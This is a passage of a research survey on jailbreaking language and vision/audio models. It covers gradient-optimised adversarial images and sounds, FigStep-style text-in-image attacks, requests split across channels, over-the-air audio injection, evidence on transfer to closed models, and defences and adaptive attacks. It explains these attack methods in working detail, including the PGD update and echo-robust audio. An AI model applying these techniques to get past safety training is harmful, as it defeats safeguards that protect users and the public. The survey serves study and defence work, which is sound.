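There are good reasons to doubt that forecast. An exam score is a poor measure of skill at jailbreaking. People also learn from each other's attacks and use models as tools. Safety training can matter more than general capability. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of their fit for target vulnerability because those models were much harder to break than expected from their scores.

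Trained attackers are another problem for the forecast. Bullwinkel and colleagues used training to raise a 7B model's attack success rate from 37% to 84.5%, even though the model is much less capable than GPT-4.1. Panfilov and colleagues changed their attackers only to remove refusals. Their curve may describe how well models attack when instructed, but underestimate what a weaker model can do after training against a stronger one.

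### Does jailbreaking still need expertise?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have made jailbreaking inexpensive and open to non-experts, but their experiments support a narrower claim because the successful attacks relied on instructions the researchers had refined through extensive testing. These instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to handle refusals. A brief order to jailbreak the target, without further guidance, did not appear to work. The attacking models mostly used the strategies they had been given, with flattery or rapport in 85% of their messages and an educational or research framing in 69%, and showed little additional creativity.

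Someone with expertise therefore still had to write the instructions, though others could reuse them without understanding how they work. *Jailbreak-Zero* further reduces the need for human strategies, but its user needs software that can generate, test and rank thousands of prompts. Training an attacker model takes even more skill and equipment. In each case, most of the expert work happens once, before the attack, and each further request needs very little expertise.

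Using language models to write attacks makes the greatest difference against weakly defended models. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only two of Hagendorff and colleagues' 70 requests, even with four attackers trying, so an amateur with the same tools would usually have failed. The result doesn't show whether an expert would have done better against that model.

Comparisons between people and attacker models have mixed results. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable attacker models performed about as well as experienced human red-teamers. They also note that people discovered several strategies that automated methods did not find on their own, such as rewriting a request in the past tense or splitting it into parts, and that these strategies worked on many models. People also outperformed an automated attack in the red-teaming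 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against defended models.

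## How can an image or a sound be optimised to break a model's safety training?

GCG has to swap whole tokens because chat services don't let users enter embeddings directly. Multi-modal models, which also accept images or sound, remove part of this obstacle. They convert each picture or recording into vectors much like word embeddings, so an attacker can adjust the vectors by adjusting the input.

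### From pixels and sound waves to vectors

In a typical open vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, a vision encoder summarises the image as a set of vectors. A smaller network, the connector, converts these into vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the user's words. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) call these converted vectors "soft-tokens". Unlike ordinary tokens, they don't have to match any word in the vocabulary.

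MiniGPT-4, an open research model not made by OpenAI, uses 32 of these vectors to represent an image 224 pixels square. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ images of that size are possible, compared with 10¹²⁸ sequences of 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary.

Sound works in a similar way. A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second for speech, which an audio encoder turns into vectors. Pixel values and sound samples are whole numbers, but the steps between them are so small that a program can treat them as continuous and round them at the end. If every component between the pixels and the model's answer is also smooth, one gradient calculation shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer.

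### Projected gradient descent

The attacker starts with an image *x* and looks for an altered version *x′* that makes a set of chosen answers more likely. If *y_i* is the chosen answer to request *r_i*, the problem is to minimise

*L*(*x′*) = −Σ log P(*y_i* | *x′*, *r_i*), with |*x′_j* − *x_j*| ≤ ε for every pixel value *j*.

The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 allows each value to change by up to 16 levels. A jailbreaker who supplies the image doesn't need this limit, because they have no reason to hide the changes. The limit matters more when a third party wants an altered image to look ordinary, and it also lets researchers measure how small a change is enough.

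The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A common version repeats the step

*x*_new = Π[*x*_old − η × sign(∇*L*(*x*_old))].

The gradient ∇*L* shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The program moves every value by the same small amount η in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then moves any value past the limit back to the nearest allowed value.

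Suppose a tester wants a captioning model to begin its description of a photograph with "Cat". The table shows how three pixel values change over two steps, using invented gradients. Each step changes a pixel by up to 3 levels, and the total change to each pixel is limited to 4 levels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| First gradient | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
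| After the first step | 97 | 153 | 197 |
| Second gradient | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| After the second step, before projection | 94 | 156 | 200 |
| After projection | 96 | 154 | 200 |

The first step should lower the loss by about 3 × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 1.05, which makes "Cat" nearly three times as likely. A real image has far more values to adjust, with 150,528 in one that is 224 pixels square and has three colours. If changing each value by one level lowered the loss by only 0.0001, changing them all would lower it by about 15 and make the target about three million times as likely. This assumes that the effects add up, which is roughly true only for small changes.

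PGD's steps are small enough for the gradient estimate to be useful, unlike GCG's jumps between words, and each step changes every pixel at once. Qi and colleagues also optimised 32 text tokens for the same objective as their images. The text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image attack did under its tightest limit on pixel changes.

### The first optimised images

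Carlini and colleagues optimised each image to make a model begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the toxic word appeared anywhere in the answer. The attack success rate was 100% on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, all open models.

The researchers set no effective limit on the changes to each image, but they measured how far it moved from its random starting point. This distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, averaged 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other models. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable, though the other models' distances were only three to five times as large.

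Text attacks did far worse. Two existing methods, each allowed to change 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, the language model that MiniGPT-4 uses unchanged. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built tests that always had a solution. They used brute force to find short inputs that made the older model GPT-2 produce an unlikely word, then tested whether the two attacks could find any input with the same effect. The better attack passed 11% of these tests and the other passed 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, they passed only 31% and 10%.

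The researchers therefore conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too. GCG's results on a small version of Vicuna supported this later in 2023, although GCG was tested on different requests and with a different definition of success. The first comparison between images and text had partly measured the weakness of the text attacks. It also measured control over the output more than harm, since a single toxic word counted as success.

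Qi and colleagues tested whether one image could jailbreak a model across many requests. They optimised an image to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, using no harmful requests in the optimisation. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each and judged them by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) per attempt.

| Input | Identity-based attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
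|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crime, yet the image made the model more likely to produce both. Qi and colleagues compare this with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. On this account, the sentences are examples of a model that doesn't refuse, and the image makes the model less likely to refuse in general.

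MiniGPT-4 was an easy target because it already complied with about half of the requests in two categories. A version of LLaVA built on the better-trained Llama 2 Chat was a stronger test. With an optimised image, the share of its answers that an automated classifier flagged as toxic rose from 9% to 52%. This test used prompts designed to draw out toxic text, so it doesn't show how often the model would have given dangerous instructions.

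Optimised images can also be fragile. Qi and colleagues added random noise to their images, then used an image-generating model to clean them up before passing them to MiniGPT-4. For the image with a pixel-change limit of 64/255, the share of toxic answers fell from 67% to between 30% and 39%, compared with 35% for an unaltered image. They had optimised the images against MiniGPT-4 without the cleaning step, so the result doesn't show how well cleaning would work against an attacker who planned for it.

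### The evidence against transfer

The need for access to the model's weights is a bigger obstacle than fragility. PGD requires gradients, so an outsider can use it against a closed commercial model only if images optimised on open models also work on the closed one. Qi and colleagues found some transfer between their three models: images optimised on one raised the share of toxic answers from another by 9 to 23 percentage points. But they reported the best of several images for each pair of models, and two of the three models contained the same language model, Vicuna.

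In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models. They used more than 40 open models and built 18 of them themselves, which let them vary the vision encoder, the language model and the training separately. They optimised each image on pairs of harmful requests and useful answers, then tested it on new requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful each answer was, and they converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100%.

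Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. But images optimised on a single model did not transfer to any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Images optimised on groups of eight models at once worked on all eight, after about as many steps as a single model required, but failed on every model outside the group.

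An image optimised on one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. The researchers tested four models that started from identical weights and differed only in whether they had received extra training data. An image optimised on one raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image optimised on eight close relatives of a target usually worked almost as well as one optimised on the target itself.

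One closely related model always resisted the optimised images. Its developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, whereas the other models' developers had trained both together from the start. This was the only difference, so whether an optimised image works probably depends on exactly how a particular connector translates it. Text attacks may transfer better between models because all language models learn from similar text, while a pattern of coloured noise has no shared meaning.

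Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that images give the optimiser too much freedom. By their rough count, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of GCG's length, but 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. An optimiser can therefore find an image that exploits the quirks of eight models but no weakness that a ninth shares. If so, optimising against more models helps little, and restricting the image might help more.

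Schaeffer and colleagues did not test closed models or claim that transfer was impossible. They also examined a paper in which Niu and colleagues claimed that image jailbreaks transferred. Niu and colleagues had counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal, so even nonsense could count, and they gave no success rates for the target models without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the paper's example requests to the same target without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

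### Do newer attacks transfer to closed models?

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that restricts the image, as Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested. During optimisation, the program repeatedly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, and penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers close in meaning to the target instead of requiring exact words. Patterns resembling letters appeared in the optimised images. The researchers suggest that these patterns transfer between models because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

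One study optimised a single image on Qwen2-VL 7B and tested it on other open models with 315 harmful requests. Because the attack also rewords each request, the study included a control with the reworded requests but no image.

| Model not used in optimisation | No attack | Changed wording only | Changed wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23% | 51% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14% | 12% | 60% |
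| LLaVA 1.6 | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 46% | 8% | 66% |

The image did not help on LLaVA, which rarely refused anyway, but it made a large difference on the other three models. This is good evidence that one image can transfer between open models that are not near-copies. The same experiments support the earlier negative result. An image made with Qi and colleagues' method had an average ASR of 41% on the models it was not optimised on, the same as with no attack. Another older method reached 98% on its source model but averaged 20% on the others.

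The effect on closed models was much smaller. On GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the average ASR rose from 20% without an attack to 32%. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so the increase for Claude, from 6% to 16%, is about five requests. These were small, inexpensive models, and Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from the set. The main comparison also has no control for the closed models that used the changed wording alone, so the wording could account for some or all of the increase.

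Two other papers report higher figures. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) gives attack success rates of 36% to 58% on Google's Gemini, compared with 1% to 5% for a basic attack. These figures compare complete attacks, so they do not show how much the image contributed. On one test set, images developed on three different open models all succeeded 51% to 58% of the time, and an older attack reached 50% to 53%. The choice of open model evidently made little difference, either because all three produced equally transferable images or because some other part of the attack accounted for much of its success.

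The most recent results, in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), are for much stronger models. The paper reports ASRs of 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep, an older attack that puts the request into the image as readable text. The newer method trains small classifiers to predict whether a target model will refuse an image and whether its answer will be harmful, then uses the predictions to guide the optimisation. This means the attacker learns from the target's past answers, unlike in Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks. The images also appear to be specific to each request, so the result is little evidence of whether one image would work for many requests.

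The choice of requests may also have raised the figures. The test set's 13 categories include financial advice and legal opinions, where the ASRs on GPT-5.6 were 60% and 56%. Cui and colleagues excluded those two categories from one of their test sets because models disagree about whether such requests are harmful, which could inflate success rates. On the closed models, Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with FigStep, but only a plain-text baseline would show how many of these requests the models would have answered anyway.

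On open models, where that baseline was reported, only about 5% of plain-text requests succeeded. Images developed on Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 79% on Gemma 3. FORCE, a rival method also designed for transfer, reached 66% and 75% on the same models. These results suggest that transfer between open models has improved, but two of them are odd. The images worked slightly better on Gemma than on Qwen, the model used to make them. For malware requests to InternVL, they succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 10% for images optimised directly on InternVL. A direct attack should normally be stronger, so independent replication is important.

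The newer papers' results are therefore closer to those of Schaeffer and colleagues than they appear from the headline numbers. Unrestricted images still transfer poorly, while restricted ones can transfer between open models. For closed models, neither Cui and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues isolate the effect of a single image used with unchanged requests and no feedback from the target. The risk is greater for a company that builds its product by lightly retraining a public model, because attackers can obtain a near-copy of the company's model, and images transferred between such near-copies even in 2024.

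### Optimised sound

The same optimisation applies to sound, with the samples of a recording in place of pixels. However, some audio models convert short stretches of sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Like words, these tokens have no values in between, which makes them hard to optimise. According to *JALMBench* (2025), which compares attacks on audio models, a method called AdvWave handles this in two phases. It first optimises the audio tokens, then searches for a waveform that produces them. It can also shape the added noise to resemble car horns or barking dogs.

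*AdvWave* (2024) claims nearly perfect success on black-box audio models with fewer than 30 queries per request. According to JALMBench, the black-box version uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on earlier failures, and a speech program to read the new version aloud. This is the same loop of attacker, target and judge used in text attacks, so its success is not evidence that optimised waveforms transfer. Best-of-N's audio results are not evidence of this either, because it altered recordings at random.

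Playing a sound through a loudspeaker adds another difficulty. The microphone picks up the original along with echoes from the walls, which can blur a carefully tuned waveform. If *x* is the sound and *h* describes the room's echoes, the microphone receives approximately

*z*(*t*) = Σ *h*(*k*) × *x*(*t* − *k*),

plus background noise. In a room with one half-strength echo, for example, a single click arrives as a click followed by a quieter one. An attacker can prepare for this by minimising the average loss over many simulated rooms,

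E_*h*[*L*(*z*)],

so that the sound doesn't depend on any one pattern of echoes. Cui and colleagues used the same principle when they rotated and resized their images during optimisation.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) accounts for echoes when optimising its sounds and reports that the sounds still work when played through the air. They come after the user's speech and don't have to be timed to match it, and a single sound can work with different spoken requests. An attacker could therefore play a sound near another person's device without controlling what that person says. This would be closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, and disguising the sound as traffic would then be useful. A sound that works in one room may still fail in another, because distance, background noise and the quality of the loudspeaker and microphone all change what the model receives.

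## Why do requests refused as text sometimes succeed as pictures, speech or video?

Some models that refuse a typed request will answer it when the same words appear in a picture or a recording, so an attacker doesn't always need gradients to exploit images or sound. Unlike optimised noise, these attacks also transfer easily between models, because any model that can process text in images will detect the same words in the picture.

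### Safety training that covers only text

Developers often build a multi-modal model from a language model that has already had safety training. They add an encoder and a connector, then train the combined model on images paired with captions, questions and answers. This teaches the model what images mean, but if the training data contains no harmful requests, the model may learn to read one in a picture without learning to refuse it. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, like the Base64 attack.

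An attacker can exploit this gap in three ways:

- Show the request as readable text in an image or video.
- Speak the request aloud, usually with a text-to-speech program.
- Divide the request between channels so that no part looks harmful alone. For example, "How do I make this at home?" is harmless with a photograph of bread but not with one of a bomb.

Many attacks combine these forms, so *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels how well each channel hides the harm in its test items. It warns that combined inputs easily bypass safeguards designed for one channel.

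### Early tests with words in pictures

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested 500 harmful questions on six open models. They reworded each question as an unfinished piece of text, put it in a picture and typed a neutral instruction to complete the text. The average ASR per request was 44.8% for the original typed questions and 82.5% for the pictures. They tried each picture five times, but in a smaller test a single attempt reached 82% on LLaVA.

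The effect depended on how well the underlying language model refused typed requests. On a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2 Chat, the ASR rose from 24% to 83%. On a version built on the poorly safety-trained Vicuna 13B, it rose only from 83% to 85%, because there were few refusals to bypass. On CogVLM, it rose from 8% to 87%, but this exaggerates the effect on refusals because CogVLM had often misunderstood the typed questions instead of refusing them.

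Gong and colleagues also tested whether the picture or the new wording was responsible, using 50 questions and three models.

| Input | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All the words of the attack, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Original question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Full attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

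The attack worked best when the harmful words were in the picture and the typed message gave the model an ordinary task. Neither the new wording nor simply moving the request from text to a picture explains the full result.

The models' internal representations partly explain why pictures can succeed where text fails. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the representations of harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when the questions were typed, but overlapped when the same questions appeared in pictures. The models evidently understood the pictures, but separated harmful from harmless questions less clearly, and refusal relies on that distinction. CogVLM didn't separate the two groups in either form, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

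*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple form of divided request. The researchers moved the key phrase from each of 1,680 questions into an image, so the typed question referred only to "this product" or something similar. Each question had three images: a generated picture of the subject, the phrase as text, and both together. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, the average attack success rate was 41% for the fully typed question, 45% with the generated picture, and 72% with the phrase as text, with or without the picture.

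These averages understate the effect on clearly harmful requests because five of the 13 categories cover politics, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where the model already answered 79% to 95% of the typed questions. In the other eight categories, an image of the written phrase was much more effective than a generated picture of the same thing. The average ASR was 11% for typed questions, 16% with the generated picture and 55% with the written phrase.

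### Requests spoken aloud

*JALMBench* found a smaller average gap for speech when it tested 246 harmful requests on 12 audio models. An automated judge rated the models' answers harmful for 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the typed ones. Most of these models are now old, and the average combines opposite effects. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM were harder to jailbreak by speech, largely because they understood it poorly. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 complied more often with spoken requests, apparently because they had too little safety training on audio.

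How a model represents sound may also matter. JALMBench suggests that text-based safety training carries over better to models that turn speech into tokens, and so handle it more like text, than to models that use continuous vectors. Attacks tended to succeed more often when spoken in accents other than American English, probably because those accents were rarer in the training data.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes tests that only convert text into speech from tests that alter pitch, speed, accent or emotional tone. A model could refuse every request read in a neutral voice and still comply when the delivery changes. Best-of-N's audio attack, for example, depended on such alterations.

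### Plain requests to newer models

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models on 363 harmful scenarios written by red-teamers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image that used the same strategy. Nine people rated every answer on a five-point scale, and any rating above the lowest counted as a success, so the successes include mildly harmful answers. The table gives the English results alongside those for each developer's earlier model.

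| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were almost equally easy to jailbreak with and without images. The older Claude and GPT models had been harder to jailbreak with images, and the gap closed partly because image attacks became more successful. The attack success rate with images was more than twice as high on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o, even though the text-only rate was much lower on GPT-5. The older figures come from an earlier study, so differences between raters may explain some of the change.

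This is also a limited test of text in images, because only 89 of the 363 scenarios put text inside the image. In 211 scenarios, the harmful words stayed in the typed message and the image was harmless.

Translation into Mexican Spanish made harmful pictures with harmless captions more effective, raising the odds of success to 1.58 times their English level, but made role-play less effective, lowering the odds to 0.45 times their English level. Ford and colleagues conclude that language and images expose separate weaknesses. Different people rated the English and Spanish answers, but a generally stricter or more lenient Spanish panel would not by itself explain changes in opposite directions.

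In a more direct comparison, *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 200 harmful requests to six models as typed text, text in an image, speech, and video combining the image and speech. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Text | Speech | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | not tested | 96% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92–93% |
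| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 94% | 90–91% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | not tested | 71% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 95% | 97% | 94–98% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 99% | 96% | 92–94% |

None of GPT-4o's valid answers to the images gave full help, although it looks like an exception. The refusal rate leaves out empty replies, which a provider's filter can cause. The other models also often gave harmless answers when they did not refuse. For typed requests, the judge found full help in only 3.1% of cases on average.

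The researchers then tested conversations of up to ten turns, in which an attacker model either wrote every message as text or switched between channels. They tested both versions of Crescendo and of an attack that uses urgency and false authority. Switching channels did not reliably increase success on any of the six models, and it reduced the success rate of the urgency and false authority attack on GPT-4o by about 12 percentage points.

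The method of attack mattered far more than the channel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave full help on 2% of requests when they were typed directly and on 46% under PAIR, which also used only text. Both figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the judge's "full help" labels in a sample from the multi-turn attacks. The difference is still much larger than any gap between channels in the table.

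### Combined and disguised requests

Models perform worse when an attack does more than repeat the request in another form. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 24 versions of each of 972 harmful requests, using text, pictures, video and speech. Some versions add noise, and many put the harmful phrase in a picture or recording that the typed instruction refers to.

A model may give a harmless answer simply because it failed to understand a complicated input. Pan and colleagues first asked each model to describe the input, then calculated

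conditional ASR = harmful answers to understood inputs / all understood inputs.

Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 videos and gives harmful answers to 12 of those. Its conditional ASR is 20% (12 of 60), while its ordinary ASR would be 12% (12 of 100), which would make the model look safer. The table shows results for six of the 11 models.

| Model | One channel | Two channels | Vision, sound and text |
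|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |

The first column averages results for text, pictures, video and speech, each used alone, so it is not a plain-text baseline. Even so, every model in the table did worse with more channels. Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on combined inputs, which suggests that resistance doesn't automatically improve with each new model.

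That comparison needs checking, because some of the Gemini 3 figures are inconsistent. The paper combines conditional ASR (*A*) and the refusal rate for understood inputs (*R*) into

safety score = (1 − *A*) × (1 + 0.5*R*) / 1.5.

For Gemini 3 Pro with two channels, *A* is 19.8% and *R* is 57.4%, which gives a score of about 0.69, but the paper reports 0.78. The paper averages scores over several versions of each request. With these two rates, that average could not exceed 0.73, so either the rates or the score must be wrong.

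A model that treats every channel alike can still be unsafe. Pan and colleagues measure consistency as exp(−5σ), where σ is the standard deviation of a model's safety scores across the 24 versions. The most consistent of the 11 models, Unified-IO2, was also the least safe. Its conditional ASR was about 60% whatever form the request took.

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) report the highest ASRs for recent flagship models. They created attacks using open models, then sent 1,100 examples of each of five attack types to closed models. Three of the types put harmful text into images, usually in a more elaborate form than a plain picture of the request. These three had ASRs of 15% to 78% on Claude Opus 4.8, 71% to 85% on GPT-5.5 and 37% to 66% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two types had ASRs of 26% to 53% on the same models.

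These results appear to contradict MUSE, but MUSE displayed familiar requests openly, while PHANTOM disguised them. PHANTOM's requests also covered milder subjects, and its automated judge could count a long, mostly harmless answer as a success if it contained some harmful material. Without a plain-text baseline, the results can't show how much the images added.

Changes between versions of Claude are better evidence that fixing one weakness can leave others open. One of the three text-in-image attacks had a success rate of 56% on Opus 4.6, 3% on Opus 4.7 and 15% on Opus 4.8, while the other two stayed between 63% and 78% on all three models. Anthropic's training or filters may protect against the first attack but not against harmful text in images generally.

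*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests even newer models on 86 scenarios, with and without multimedia material. The material raised the ASR from 7.1% to 19.0% on Claude Opus 5, from 9.5% to 19.0% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 38.1% to 59.5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, these attacks try to deceive an AI agent, so they are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaks. A forged document can make a lie more convincing even to a model that refuses harmful requests equally well whatever format they come in.

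### Defences and their costs

The most direct remedy is to include every channel in safety training. Pan and colleagues found that further training on image-and-text examples generally worked better than only changing how a finished model generates answers. But the existing training sets covered few combinations of channels, so the models still faced unfamiliar inputs. Converting the examples into more channels helped, though the same amount of training was less effective for more complex combinations. A model may have to work out that a sentence, a picture and a recording, each harmless alone, together form a harmful request, which is harder than recognising one harmful phrase.

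Another defence is to transcribe the words in pictures and speech and check them with a text safety classifier. Pan and colleagues' quality checks suggest that transcription is usually accurate for simple inputs. Before any corrections, software exactly recovered the words in 97.8% of their text images, 98.4% of their clear recordings and 95.2% of their noisy ones. A good text classifier could therefore check most plain requests in these forms.

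Transcribing the input and checking the text is less useful against attackers who expect it. Gong and colleagues reported that text-recognition checks did not stop their attack, and that they jailbroke GPT-4V and GPT-4o by splitting the text into harmless-looking pieces. A transcript also leaves out what an object looks like or how a speaker sounds. The classifier needs the picture or a good description of it, along with the user's words.

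Checking each channel separately can also increase false refusals. If filters for text, images and sound each wrongly block 1% of harmless inputs, and their errors are independent, together they will block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless messages that use all three. They could still miss a harmful request split across channels, because each part may be harmless alone.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can compare its parts, including those sent several turns apart, but it needs more computation and must be able to interpret every channel. Wang and colleagues warn that MUSE's judge could overlook harm spread over several answers because it received only the current answer and the attacker's goal.

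Filtering the model's answers avoids part of the problem, because harmful answers are usually text whatever form the request took. In JALMBench, the best filter of this kind reduced the average attack success rate by 18.0 percentage points. The best defence that added safety instructions to the prompt reduced it by 19.6 points, but made the models noticeably less useful on ordinary tasks. The average reduction across all five defences was only about 11 points.

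Evidence is mixed on whether safety instructions stop attacks that use images. Liu and colleagues found that telling models to refuse harmful questions made their attack succeed much less often, while Gong and colleagues found that changing the system prompt didn't stop theirs. Both studies tested open models from 2023 and used fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the new instructions.

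### Has the gap closed?

The strongest models tested both ways probably now refuse a plain request shown as text in an image about as often as the same request typed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash refused the images slightly more often. In 2023, by contrast, a picture of the words could bypass most of a model's safety training.

It is too early to conclude the same for disguised or divided requests. Omni-SafetyBench and PHANTOM both found high success rates on recent models, but neither reports a matched plain-text result for each attack. A better test would send the same disguised request with and without the image, allow the same number of attempts for each, and have people check the answers.

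Public evidence is most limited for speech and video. MUSE tested Claude and GPT-4o only on text and images, and Gemini was the only closed model family in Omni-SafetyBench because its interface accepted vision, sound and text together. Most of the speech and video results for closed models therefore concern Gemini. *MCBench* (2026) describes a shortage of safety tests for models that process sight, sound and speech together, though its test is not designed for jailbreaks.

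The video tests in MUSE showed words on screen with a synthetic voice, and those in Omni-SafetyBench used similar displays and short generated clips. These tests provide little evidence about videos whose harmful meaning depends on the order of events. They also do not cover live conversations, in which a user can interrupt, change tone or point a camera at something new while the model is answering.

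## What happens to defences when the attacker adapts to them?

Many of the defence results described so far come from tests against attacks that predate the defence. A real attacker can study a defence for weak points, so a fair test needs someone who does the same. Cryptographers have worked on this assumption since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this principle to "the enemy knows the system". Designs tend to leak, and a leaked key is much easier to replace than a leaked design.

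Most jailbreak defences have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which keeps a system secure even when attackers know how the rest of it works. A company can keep the weights of its safety classifier private, but attackers can still learn what it blocks by sending it prompts.

### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers on image recognition were the first to see defences fail against attackers who adapted to them. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and dozens of papers proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed high robustness to adaptive, white-box attacks. Seven relied mainly on "obfuscating" the gradient, which made it useless to an attacker but didn't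 correct the classifier's mistakes. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Some of these defences clean up the image with a function *g* before the classifier *f* sees it. If *g* involves sudden jumps, such as rounding, it has no useful gradient and ordinary projected gradient descent fails. But a cleaned picture has to look much like the original, so *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The attacker can therefore run the real defence to get the classifier's output, then pretend that *g* did nothing when working out which pixels to change:

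∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*(*z*), evaluated at *z* = *g*(*x*).

The gradient estimate is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Athalye and colleagues ran a broad attack of this kind, which one defence paper had dismissed as computationally impossible, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

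Adversarial training held up better. It chooses the model's weights θ to solve

min_θ E[max_δ loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ)], with every change in δ limited to ε.

The inner part finds the change δ to image *x* that most increases the current model's error on the correct label *y*. The outer part trains the model to label the altered image correctly. One model trained this way kept 47% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its developers' claims. Another team had added a gradient-obscuring step to the same training and reported 80% accuracy. Under the new attack, that model's accuracy was 30%, so the extra step had made it worse.

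Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. They also recommend counting an input as broken if any of several attacks works on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the requests, each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets 100%.

### The loop behind adaptive attacks

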